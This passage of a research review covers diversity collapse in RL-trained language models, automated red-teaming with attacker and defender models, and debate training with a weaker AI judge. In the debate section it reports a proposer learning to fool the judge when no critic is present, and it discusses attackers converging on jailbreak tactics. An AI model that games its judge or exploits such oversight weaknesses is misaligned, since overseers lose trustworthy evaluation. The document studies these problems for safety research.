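No algorithm lost entropy here, so there was no collapse to prevent. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that the Qwen3 models had already been trained heavily on this kind of problem, which would leave little to gain from exploration. Luo and colleagues also found that too much entropy hampers training. When they removed the 0.3 target, even a multiplier of 1.05 made entropy grow steadily, and multipliers of 2 or more made it diverge.

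Higher entropy can reduce coverage, which it is meant to protect. Xu and colleagues added a fixed entropy bonus to GRPO, and entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 31.7%, but pass@32 fell from 59.8% to 50.1%. DAPO's limits had a similar but milder effect, raising accuracy to 30.5% and lowering pass@32 to 57.7%. A developer who looked only at entropy and accuracy would have missed the drop in coverage in both cases.

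Entropy flow optimization did better, with a pass@32 of 62.4% against 61.3% for GRPO with the same update schedule. That 1.1-point lead is only a third of one problem, because AIME 2024 has 30 problems. The measurements are also noisy. For the entropy bonus, Xu and colleagues report a pass@16 three points below pass@8, even though extra attempts can't lower a fixed model's chance of at least one success.

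### Rewarding rare answers

These methods all act on tokens, and the variety they add could be in the wording or in the approach. Another method is to reward variety in whole outputs. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) rewarded variety in final answers, which are easy to compare. Even in large samples, their models gave fewer than 50 different answers to a mathematics question on average.

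Narrowing spreads even to questions that cause no direct update because every answer is wrong. During training, models gave fewer different answers to these questions than the starting model did in the same number of attempts.

One remedy gives an answer a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the model has already given it to that question. Subtracting 0.5 turns the bonus into a penalty once N exceeds four. A second remedy penalizes an answer in proportion to how many others in its group match it. Both generally improved pass@k over GRPO on competition mathematics, for k from 1 to 32. By the end of training, the second had kept more of this advantage at high k than the first.

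They also counted the different answers in groups of eight:

| | Solved questions | Unsolved questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.28 | 4.81 | 2.88 |
| Bonus for rare answers | 2.27 | 4.86 | 2.93 |
| Penalty on repeats | 2.28 | 5.39 | 3.23 |

The penalty on repeats added variety almost entirely on questions the model had not solved. Variety is useful there because the model needs to try something else. But the extra answers were all wrong, and counting different answers does not show whether the model used different methods to reach them.

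The method would need to change to work for a critic, because nearly all critiques conclude that the proposer is wrong. One option is to treat the step that a critique attacks as its "answer". This would discourage the critic from attacking the same step every time, although it would count different arguments against the same step as the same answer.

### Rewarding rare approaches

The most direct attempt to preserve strategies is by Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*. A larger language model reads eight solutions to a problem and groups them by their main approach, ignoring differences in wording and algebra. The training program then multiplies each solution's advantage by

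1 / f^α

where f is the number of solutions that share its approach and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength.

Suppose six of eight critiques win by redoing the algebra, one wins by questioning attainability, and one loses. GRPO gives each winner an advantage of 0.38, so the algebra objection gets six times as much total reinforcement as the attainability check. With α = 1, each algebra critique's advantage falls to 0.063, so the two approaches get equal total reinforcement and the algebra objection no longer benefits from being more common.

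The same division applies to failures, so a single failed attempt at a rare approach gets the full penalty, while six failed attempts at a common one each get a sixth of it. This could discourage exploration, because a critic that is still learning a difficult refutation and often gets it wrong might stop trying it.

Hu and colleagues summarize coverage by averaging pass@k over all values of k up to a maximum. For an 8-billion-parameter model tested on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert-written benchmark, the average up to k = 128 was 0.251 before training and 0.242 after GRPO. Rewarding rare approaches raised it to 0.264. On this test, two token-level methods delivered most of the same benefit. DAPO reached 0.258, and a method that concentrates updates on a few uncertain tokens reached 0.261.

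To count distinct methods, the researchers collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems and checked by hand which of those methods appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model used as many methods as the untrained one on 16 problems and more on the other four. On one geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two. This is encouraging because ordinary training tends to reduce the number of methods.

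The comparison is still weak evidence that the reward for rarity made the difference, because it did not include a model trained with GRPO. Only correct answers counted, so a model that solved a problem more often had more chances to show a second method. A model could therefore have scored higher after training even if its mix of methods had not changed.

### Replacing the answer key with a judge

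Nearly all of these experiments reward outputs that pass an automatic check, so a rare success is normally a real one. With a fallible judge, extra credit for rare successes would equally reinforce a valid refutation and an unusual argument that fools the judge. The model that groups the arguments could also make mistakes, and a critic might learn to present one objection in ways that the model counts as several.

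Accuracy gains would not show that the critic had kept its range of arguments, since it could win more debates just by getting better at algebra. Another reason for caution is that token-level fixes reportedly did not restore the variety of attacks in experiments with attackers trained against other models.

Rewards for rare approaches also work only if the model still samples those approaches. Hu and colleagues measure rarity only within the group of solutions sampled for one problem, so their method would have to start before the critic's range of arguments narrows.

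## Studies of open-ended writing by preference-trained models

Chatbot developers already train models against something like a debate judge. In preference training, people or AI models compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. The developer first trains a base model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the fine-tuned model to score highly with the reward model, usually with a KL penalty. A common shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains on the preferred and rejected answers themselves.

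An automatic check gives every correct answer the same reward, however it is written, whereas a preference score depends on the whole text, including its tone and how familiar it sounds. Most open-ended prompts also have many acceptable answers. Preference training resembles debate more closely than mathematics training does in one respect, because a critique is also prose that a reader judges. But none of the studies below rewarded a model for winning an argument, and no model faced an opponent that could exploit its repetition.

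### Which stage of training narrows the output

An early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compared a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with the same model after reinforcement learning. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts. After reinforcement learning, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning. A third measure, based on how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference. Initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions also showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better. A stronger KL penalty, which should have preserved more variety, reduced diversity further.

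Kirk and colleagues could isolate the effect of reinforcement learning because they compared one model before and after it. Most later studies compare finished chatbots, which have been through several stages of training on different data, so their results can't show how much of the sameness came from reinforcement learning.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, could separate the stages because the makers of Olmo 3, an open model, publish a copy after each one. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

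| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Verifiable rewards | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The model lost the most diversity while learning to imitate examples, before it had received any reward. The Think version imitated the answers of just two other models, while the Instruct version learned from more varied sources. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the diversity that Think had lost, so training on broader examples can restore some variety.

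The 93% in the last row is weak evidence about debate. On a story-writing task, the models trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all of the base model's diversity, but their stories were also no better than the base model's. Their rewards had nothing to do with stories, so training put little pressure on how they wrote them, whereas a critic is rewarded directly for its arguments.

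Some of the lost diversity was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% on a set of programming problems. On the story task, the Think model's diversity of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A critic could likewise vary its wording more while raising fewer kinds of objection.

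Preference training reduced diversity more in another model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, had successive versions of the model continue poems. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so the preference stage removed about half of what was left. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 on 100 open-ended prompts and found that answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning and that later stages increased the similarity only modestly.

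Fortier and colleagues trace the sameness to the base model. They asked three base models for metaphors, using a prompt that opened with a cheerful, chatbot-like offer of help. One model used a river in 87% of its metaphors for time, and another used a thief in 85%. A plainer prompt produced more varied metaphors. They also fine-tuned a base model on a single food metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich, but the model did not pick up any of them. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), however, describes post-training as the most consistently identified cause of flattened output. The two views are compatible if post-training mostly strengthens outputs that are already likely under the base model, as the covariance formula for entropy would predict.

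### Readers' taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that preference data would narrow a model even with a perfect training algorithm, because people like text that sounds familiar. They write the reward for a text y as

r(y) = quality of y + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise

where π_ref(y) is the probability that the base model gives to y, a stand-in for how typical the text is. If α is positive, raters prefer the more typical of two equally good texts.

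The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and α was 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another.

With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for this reward is

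π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × exp(quality of y/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The preference for familiar text raises the original odds between two equally good objections to the power γ. If α equals β, γ is 2, so odds of 14 to 1 in favour of the common objection become 196 to 1. A weaker KL penalty makes γ larger. The measured values of α can't be used directly in this formula, because they come from probabilities averaged per word or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text.

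Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A predictable answer may be clearer, and raters would then be right to call it more helpful, so α probably mixes bias with good judgment. A debate judge's preference for predictable answers would matter most when two objections are about equally convincing, and an unusual refutation that settles the question could still win easily.

### Similar answers from different models

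A developer could cover one critic's gaps with another if models trained by different companies had different habits. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how alike models are by collecting 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They compared the answers using text embeddings, where a similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

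These numbers are less striking beside a better baseline. Answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues note that this is only a reference for the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, using pairs that responded to the same prompt with different ideas as the baseline. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the baseline doesn't account for all of the repetition. The lower averages between models, however, are close to what different ideas would produce.

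Counting ideas directly gives clearer evidence of concentration. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to, which was a river in 90% of the original answers. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline for the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues collected crowdsourced answers to three prompts but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study in which Wenger and Kenett gave standardized creativity tests to both people and models. The models' answers resembled one another substantially more than people's did, even after allowing for differences in answer structure.

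### The range of arguments

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to debate. Its 195 questions come from a *New York Times* series in which several invited writers answered each question with a short essay. Five models from different companies wrote essays on the same questions. Another model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped.

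Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up on total sterility, an argument that only two of nine human writers made. Other human writers discussed religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

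The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between human writers and models. Editors presumably invited writers who would disagree, and the researchers picked one representative argument per model, which leaves out arguments that a model makes only occasionally. But the models' supporting arguments were also less varied. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human writers' supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

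Kim and colleagues also asked each model for a set of essays that differed as widely as possible. A typical model produced 50% to 55% of the distinct human arguments, and the five models together produced 73.9%. If each model had an independent 50% chance of finding each argument, all five would miss only 3%. They missed 26%, so the models largely missed the same arguments. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single person had made.

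For debate, this suggests that a critic from another company would catch some flaws that the proposer's own model overlooks, but fewer than one might expect from the number of models. The problem is greater when one model plays both roles, as in the training by Kenton and colleagues. The proposer may make a mistake without recognizing it, and the critic, which has the same weights, may miss it too. The false answer may then win even though the proposer wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The different prompts for the two roles may help, since a model looking for faults can notice things it missed while writing.

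An argument missing from a collection of essays is weaker evidence of a problem than a refutation missing from a debate. Questions about cleanliness have no correct answer to check against, and Kim and colleagues measured the variety of the arguments, not their soundness. A critic in a debate also responds to a specific answer, which may help it find the right objection.

An AI judge could further reduce argument diversity. Kim and colleagues had six automatic evaluators score essays with common and unique arguments from the same debates. All six favoured the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates. This doesn't prove bias, because arguments that several writers reach independently may often be better, but training against such an evaluator would still make rare arguments rarer. Judges may also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*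 (2025), a 70-billion-parameter judge scored 38 models and gave higher scores to those more similar to it than to others of the same accuracy.

### Variety that a prompt can recover

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time may still be able to give others. Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a prompt that asks the model for several answers in one response, each with an estimated probability. On the poem task, the Tülu model after DPO kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity when asked for one continuation at a time, and 66.8% with verbalized sampling. The weights were the same in both tests, so training must have suppressed the extra variety without erasing it.

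Most of the gain in diversity may come from asking for several answers at once, because the model can see what it has already written and avoid repeating it. Human raters scored the diversity of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes requested as a list scored 2.93, and jokes requested as a list with probabilities scored 3.01. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems, which scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39 under the same three methods. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, asking for all possible answers covered 92.8% of the correct ones, while asking for probabilities as well covered 87.2%.

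A debate critic could use the same technique to list several kinds of objection in its private reasoning, which would give training more chances to reinforce a rare refutation. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploration in reinforcement learning as one use for their method, but they don't test whether the variety persists once a reward favours some items on the list over others.

Prompts can also make answers more varied without adding ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors using several prompts, including one telling them to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the poet prompt, the embeddings of the answers spread over more than three times as many dimensions by one measure, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The prompt therefore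 seems to have made models use their existing ideas more evenly, which would help a critic produce a refutation it rarely gives, but not one it lacks.

Enough one-sided training can leave a model unable to argue the other side even when prompted to. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models to favour one side of everyday value conflicts, such as individual choice against group loyalty. When told explicitly to answer from the other side, the models did well at first but got worse as training continued, whether by supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF. They also got worse on topics that training had not covered. In multiple-choice tests, models that failed usually picked the trained side regardless of which side they were told to take. Some models could still argue for the other side in their own words for a while, but that ability later declined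 too.

In most of these failures, the model also failed to recognize which answer expressed the requested view. Refusals explained only a small share. Dierking and colleagues then trained the models only to identify the view behind an answer. This restored much of the lost ability to argue the other side and left the models' usual preferences mostly unchanged. Similar training might help a critic that no longer varies its objections when prompted to, if the developer has examples of the missing kind of objection.

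## Experiments with attackers trained against other models

The writing models above had no opponent that could exploit their repetition, but automated red teaming provides one. Red teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. In the automated version, an attacker model writes a prompt, a defender model replies, and a judge decides whether the reply is harmful. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for harmful replies. Some researchers keep the defender fixed, while others train it to resist the attacks as they change. Comparing the two setups shows whether an adapting opponent keeps a model's methods varied, as some arguments for debate assume.

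### How an attacker resembles a critic

An attacker and a debate critic both look for weaknesses in another model's behaviour and earn a reward only when they find one. Training can reinforce a rare kind of attack or refutation only if the model samples it. If the attacker or critic narrows to a few kinds, the defender doesn't learn to resist attacks it never sees, and the proposer has no incentive to stop telling lies that the critic never refutes.

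Red teaming has its own version of the honesty argument. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, prove that the defender replies safely to every possible prompt at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its own policy. If some prompt drew a harmful reply, the attacker could win every time by always sending it, so at equilibrium the attacker must already be winning every time. But then the defender could do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. As in debate, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach such a point, and a weakness can remain if the attacker never tries the prompt that exposes it.

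Attackers may lose more diversity than critics would, because an attacker chooses its prompt before the defender acts. If one kind of attack works for every harmful request, the attacker loses nothing by repeating it, whereas a critic moves second and has to fit its objection to the answer it is criticizing. The two games also reward different things. A red-teaming judge looks at the defender's reply, so an attack only has to get a harmful one, while a critique is supposed to win only if it is right.

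### A fixed defender and a moving one

In Self-RedTeam, a method from Liu and colleagues, one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, and wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request. Both roles reason privately before they write. For comparison, the researchers also trained an attacker against a fixed defender.

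After about 200 training steps, they sampled roughly 250 attacks from each attacker. GPT-4o then assigned every attack to one of 35 tactics in a published taxonomy:

| | Fixed defender | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common tactic | 86.3% | 29.8% |
| Entropy over tactics, in bits | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| Effective number of tactics | 1.9 | 4.6 |

Against the fixed defender, 214 of 248 attacks used the same tactic. The self-play attacker used tactics much more evenly, although three still made up 82% of its attacks. Its attacks were also slightly more varied than those of the model before training, scoring 0.866 compared with 0.832 on an embedding-based measure of diversity.

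However, an adapting opponent was not enough by itself to keep the attacks diverse. When Liu and colleagues removed private reasoning from self-play, the attacks became the least diverse of all, even less diverse than those of the attacker with a fixed target. Private reasoning may let an attacker, like a critic, weigh several options before choosing one. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained could also reason privately.

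As a side effect of sharing weights between the roles, the attacker in one Llama model refused to write the attack in 25% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for the attackers in three Qwen models. Liu and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the original Llama model's tendency to refuse too often, which carried over into the attacking role. A single model that learns both debate roles could likewise carry habits from one into the other.

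### Narrow attacks despite high token entropy

Microsoft's AdvGRPO method gave a less encouraging result. It trains separate attacker and defender models with GRPO, switching between them every ten steps. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches even though the defender kept learning.

Some of this narrowing may have happened before joint training, because the attacker had already been trained against a fixed model. When both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones. Removing the attacker's earlier training also left the defender less safe on average. But that earlier training may have led the attacker to rely on one method, and Bullwinkel and colleagues give no diversity figures for joint training that would separate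 the effects of the two stages.

They do give figures for attackers trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, which they used to test two ways of preserving token entropy. One was an entropy bonus on the first five tokens, where they expected the attacker to commit to a strategy. The other was the entropy flow method by Xu and colleagues, which balances updates that raise entropy against those that lower it. All three attackers trained for 200 steps and then wrote eight attacks per request:

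| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | Entropy flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy, in nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus made attacks slightly more varied but less successful. Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples and found that the changes were mostly superficial. A somewhat larger bonus made entropy explode and the text become incoherent. Entropy flow did not change which strategy was dominant.

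Entropy flow had little to correct in this experiment because the updates that raised and lowered entropy were already nearly in balance. Even with no entropy control, the attacker ended with about four times the token entropy that Xu and colleagues' mathematics model had at the start of training. The result shows that strategies can narrow without a severe entropy collapse, but it doesn't show that entropy flow would fail during one.

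### Twenty-four updates against a learning defender

Two studies from November 2026 measured how variety changes during joint training. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO against a smaller defender. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, and its reward depended only on whether the attacks succeeded. After every second attacker update, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked.

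To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests outside the training set, then averaged the embedding distance between attacks on the same request. In three runs with different random seeds, this distance fell by 36% to 40% over 24 updates:

| | Distance before | Distance after | First attacks that succeeded, before | First attacks that succeeded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
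| Run 1 | 0.221 | 0.143 | 4% | 73% |
| Run 2 | 0.228 | 0.137 | 0% | 58% |
| Run 3 | 0.235 | 0.143 | 0% | 81% |

The success rates are for attacks on the original, untrained defender. By the end, at least one of the eight attacks worked for every request, so the attacker looked better than ever on the measure developers usually watch.

Variety rose before it fell. In run 1 it was 41% above its starting level after the first update and stayed above that level for eight updates. In run 2 it peaked at 66% above. A short experiment could therefore have suggested that training made the attacker more varied.

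Longer attacks account for part of the decline, since long texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the decline shrank to between 28% and 33%. Tava also chose to end training after seeing a clear decline in the late results, which could make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. Because the defender was learning in every run, the study couldn't isolate the effect of that learning.

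### The same attacker with the defender frozen

To answer that question, the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), compared three versions of the training: one with the learning defender, one with the defender frozen, and one with a learning defender but the attacker's learning rate halved. Each version had a single run from the same seed. Diversity retention is the average embedding distance as a fraction of its starting value, so 1 means no loss.

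| | Learning defender | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First update with retention below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that succeeded after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that succeeded after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

After 12 updates, the attacker trained against a learning defender had kept most of its variety, while the one trained against a frozen defender had lost half. After 24 updates, the two differed little. When Tava drew fresh samples from the two final attackers, their order reversed, with retention of 0.516 for the attacker trained against the learning defender and 0.562 for the other.

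Slower learning does not fully explain the delay. Among checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.87 with the learning defender and 0.64 with the frozen one. Above 70% success, the averages were 0.55 and 0.51. The half-rate attacker was still less successful than the other two at the end, so some of its remaining variety may be due to its having learned less.

Tava concludes that defender updates delayed narrowing by about six attacker updates without preventing it. The length of the delay is much less certain than the final result. In the first study, which used the same joint training, retention first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11. The frozen run fell below 0.75 at update 10, so the delay relative to those three runs would have been at most two updates. There is better evidence that the attacker in the frozen run narrowed further early on. At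 update 12, the four runs with a learning defender had retained 0.70, 0.76, 0.70 and 0.89, compared with 0.50 in the frozen run. But there was only one frozen run, and two runs can differ by chance. Retention in the frozen run and its learning counterpart already differed by 0.16 after the second update, even though their settings had been identical until then.

### Why the favourite attack kept winning

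The covariance formula predicts that entropy will fall as long as a model's common outputs earn more reward than its rare ones. Tava's records fit this well. In the last four updates with the learning defender, 83% to 88% of training attacks opened with the same four words, compared with at most 16% around updates 7 to 11. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. These rates are against the current defender, so the defender's training had not made the most common attack a losing one.

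In all 72 attacker updates of the first study, successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general. In the follow-up, during the first half of training, an attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if its closest match in the previous batch had succeeded. If the defender had been forcing the attacker to abandon old methods, this advantage should have shrunk after each defender update. With the learning defender, the advantage was 14.1 points just after an update and 12.7 points otherwise, a difference well within the noise.

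The random choice of which attacks to train on did not favour the common ones, so it probably does not explain the loss of variety. Very large updates were not the main cause either, because the half-rate attacker made only small updates and still lost almost 30% of its variety. The remaining explanation is the reward, which depends only on whether an attack succeeds. Tava did not test this by changing the reward, or measure whether rewarded attacks became more probable, so this explanation is only inferred from associations.

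A diversity measure based on overlapping three-word strings did not detect the decline. It stayed near its maximum throughout because even similar attacks on the same request shared few such strings. The attacker was therefore repeating a method increasingly often, but in different words.

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter attacker against fixed targets. Its successful attacks were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model's. The drop may have been small because much of the variety came from the prompts, each of which gave the attacker a specific goal and suggested an approach.

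Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks unlike those of the untrained model. In one set-up, successful attacks became more diverse than before training, and more of them worked for goals that training had not covered. This supports the view that rewarding only success contributes to narrowing. In another set-up, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded, which shows that adding a novelty reward can do more harm than good. The reward was also an imperfect measure of variety, because it compared new attacks with a fixed set of old ones and not with each other. An attacker could have earned it by switching to a single new method.

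### Does an adapting opponent preserve variety?

Self-RedTeam suggests that training against a learning defender keeps attacks diverse, while AdvGRPO and Tava's experiments suggest that it doesn't, or does so only briefly. Part of the disagreement could come from measurement. Liu and colleagues counted tactics across many requests, while Tava measured embedding distances between attacks on the same request. An attacker that used a different method for each request, but only one method per request, could look varied by the first measure and narrow by the second. But in Tava's run with a learning defender, the distance between attacks on different requests also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136, so comparing across requests instead of within them doesn't resolve the disagreement.

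Tactic counts and embedding distances can also disagree. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven broad families. At the end of run 1 in the first study, 79% of these attacks belonged to one family, which gives an effective number of about two families. Run 3 ended with four families that each had between 17% and 32%, or an effective number of about four. Yet both runs lost a similar share of their embedding distance. The runs differed only in their random seeds and draws, but the gap between their effective numbers is not much smaller than the gap between 1.9 and 4.6 in Self-RedTeam. The taxonomies differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason not to rely on tactic counts from one or two trained models. Liu and colleagues have firmer evidence from their embedding and wording measures, which average three runs. On those measures, the attacker with a fixed defender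 lost variety while self-play stayed diverse.

The main version of self-play also trained the model to imitate 30,000 of its own earlier answers, which might have kept it closer to its original behavior. But this imitation explains little of the result. Without it, entropy over tactics was 2.08 bits instead of 2.20, still more than twice the 0.90 bits of the attacker with a fixed target.

Training length is harder to rule out as an explanation for the different results. If Tava had stopped after 12 updates, the follow-up would have agreed with Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 steps, and narrowing might have come later. But the two schedules can't be converted into each other, because Tava's 24 updates contained about 1,500 small optimizer steps on an added set of weights, while Self-RedTeam changed all of the model's weights at a much lower learning rate.

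The opponent's strength may matter most. Tava's defender took only about 12 optimizer steps at each update, and 57% to 65% of training attacks still succeeded at the end. The Self-RedTeam defender eventually gave harmless replies almost every time. Training puts little pressure on an attacker to change a method that wins more than half the time, but much more once the defender blocks that method. This explanation fits both results, though nobody has tested it by varying only the defender's strength.

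A stronger opponent would help only up to a point, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every attack in a group fails. The opponent has to beat the attacker's favourite method but leave other methods that sometimes work. The same holds for a proposer facing a critic.

### Attacks the defender never met

For a defender, the cost of a narrow attacker should appear on attacks unlike those in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter defender on four sets of attacks, before and after joint training with attackers of two sizes. The figures are the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

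| Test set | Before training | After training with 7B attacker | After training with 14B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 23.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| HarmBench | 18.8 | 8.1 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9 | 31.7 | 21.2 |
| Attacks collected from public use | 39.3 | 25.7 | 24.0 |

Training with the larger attacker reduced successful attacks by 93% on WildGuardTest but by only 39% on the last set, whose attacks differ in style from those the defender had trained on. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow range of training attacks may explain this weakness. They also stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender more closely to that range. They did not test whether training with a more varied attacker would remove the weakness.

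Self-RedTeam provides an indirect check, because its attacker was more varied. Liu and colleagues compared defenders trained through self-play with defenders trained on a fixed set of prompts, using the same imitation training for both. On WildJailbreak, self-play did better in all five models. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 37% of attacks succeeded after self-play and 51% after training on fixed prompts. On the attacks collected from public use, however, the two methods were within one percentage point in four of the five models.

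The gains on WildJailbreak may partly reflect familiarity, since the requests that the attacker rewrote in training came from the same dataset. Training against a more varied attacker therefore did not reliably protect the defender against unfamiliar attacks. Using four or five tactics instead of two helps only if the additional tactics prepare the defender for the attacks it will later face.

The AdvGRPO defender stopped more than 98% of attacks on its best test set, but someone who used only attacks collected from public use would still succeed about a quarter of the time. The same limit would apply to a critic with four or five kinds of objection, because its opponent also chooses where to attack.

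## Training runs with actual debaters

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about stories. Each debater argued for an assigned answer, and the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. After the debaters' training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words, and the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Refutation seemed to make little difference, since the judge did just as well on one-turn debates, in which neither side could answer the other.

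Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to defend a false answer. In the 2026 experiments on mathematics, the proposer chooses its own answer and has no reason to lie unless lying increases its reward. Those experiments therefore test more closely whether a proposer drifts towards lies that its critic no longer refutes.

### Mathematics with a weaker judge

The most extensive experiment is by Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems, which resembled those in the AIME math competition. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so the judge had to assess work beyond its own ability, as a human supervisor might. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results, not in debate training.

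For comparison, they trained the same starting model without a critic, so that the judge read each solution alone. They also trained it with verifiable rewards from the answer key, as an approximate ceiling:

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Verifiable rewards | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak of the two judge-based methods, but note that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

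Debate's larger benefit came after accuracy peaked. Accuracy stayed near its peak with debate, but without a critic it fell while the reward kept rising, which means that the proposer was learning to fool the judge. This stability matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

To track the judge's performance, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If the judge accepts a correct answers and rejects b, and accepts c wrong answers and rejects d, the coefficient is

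(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

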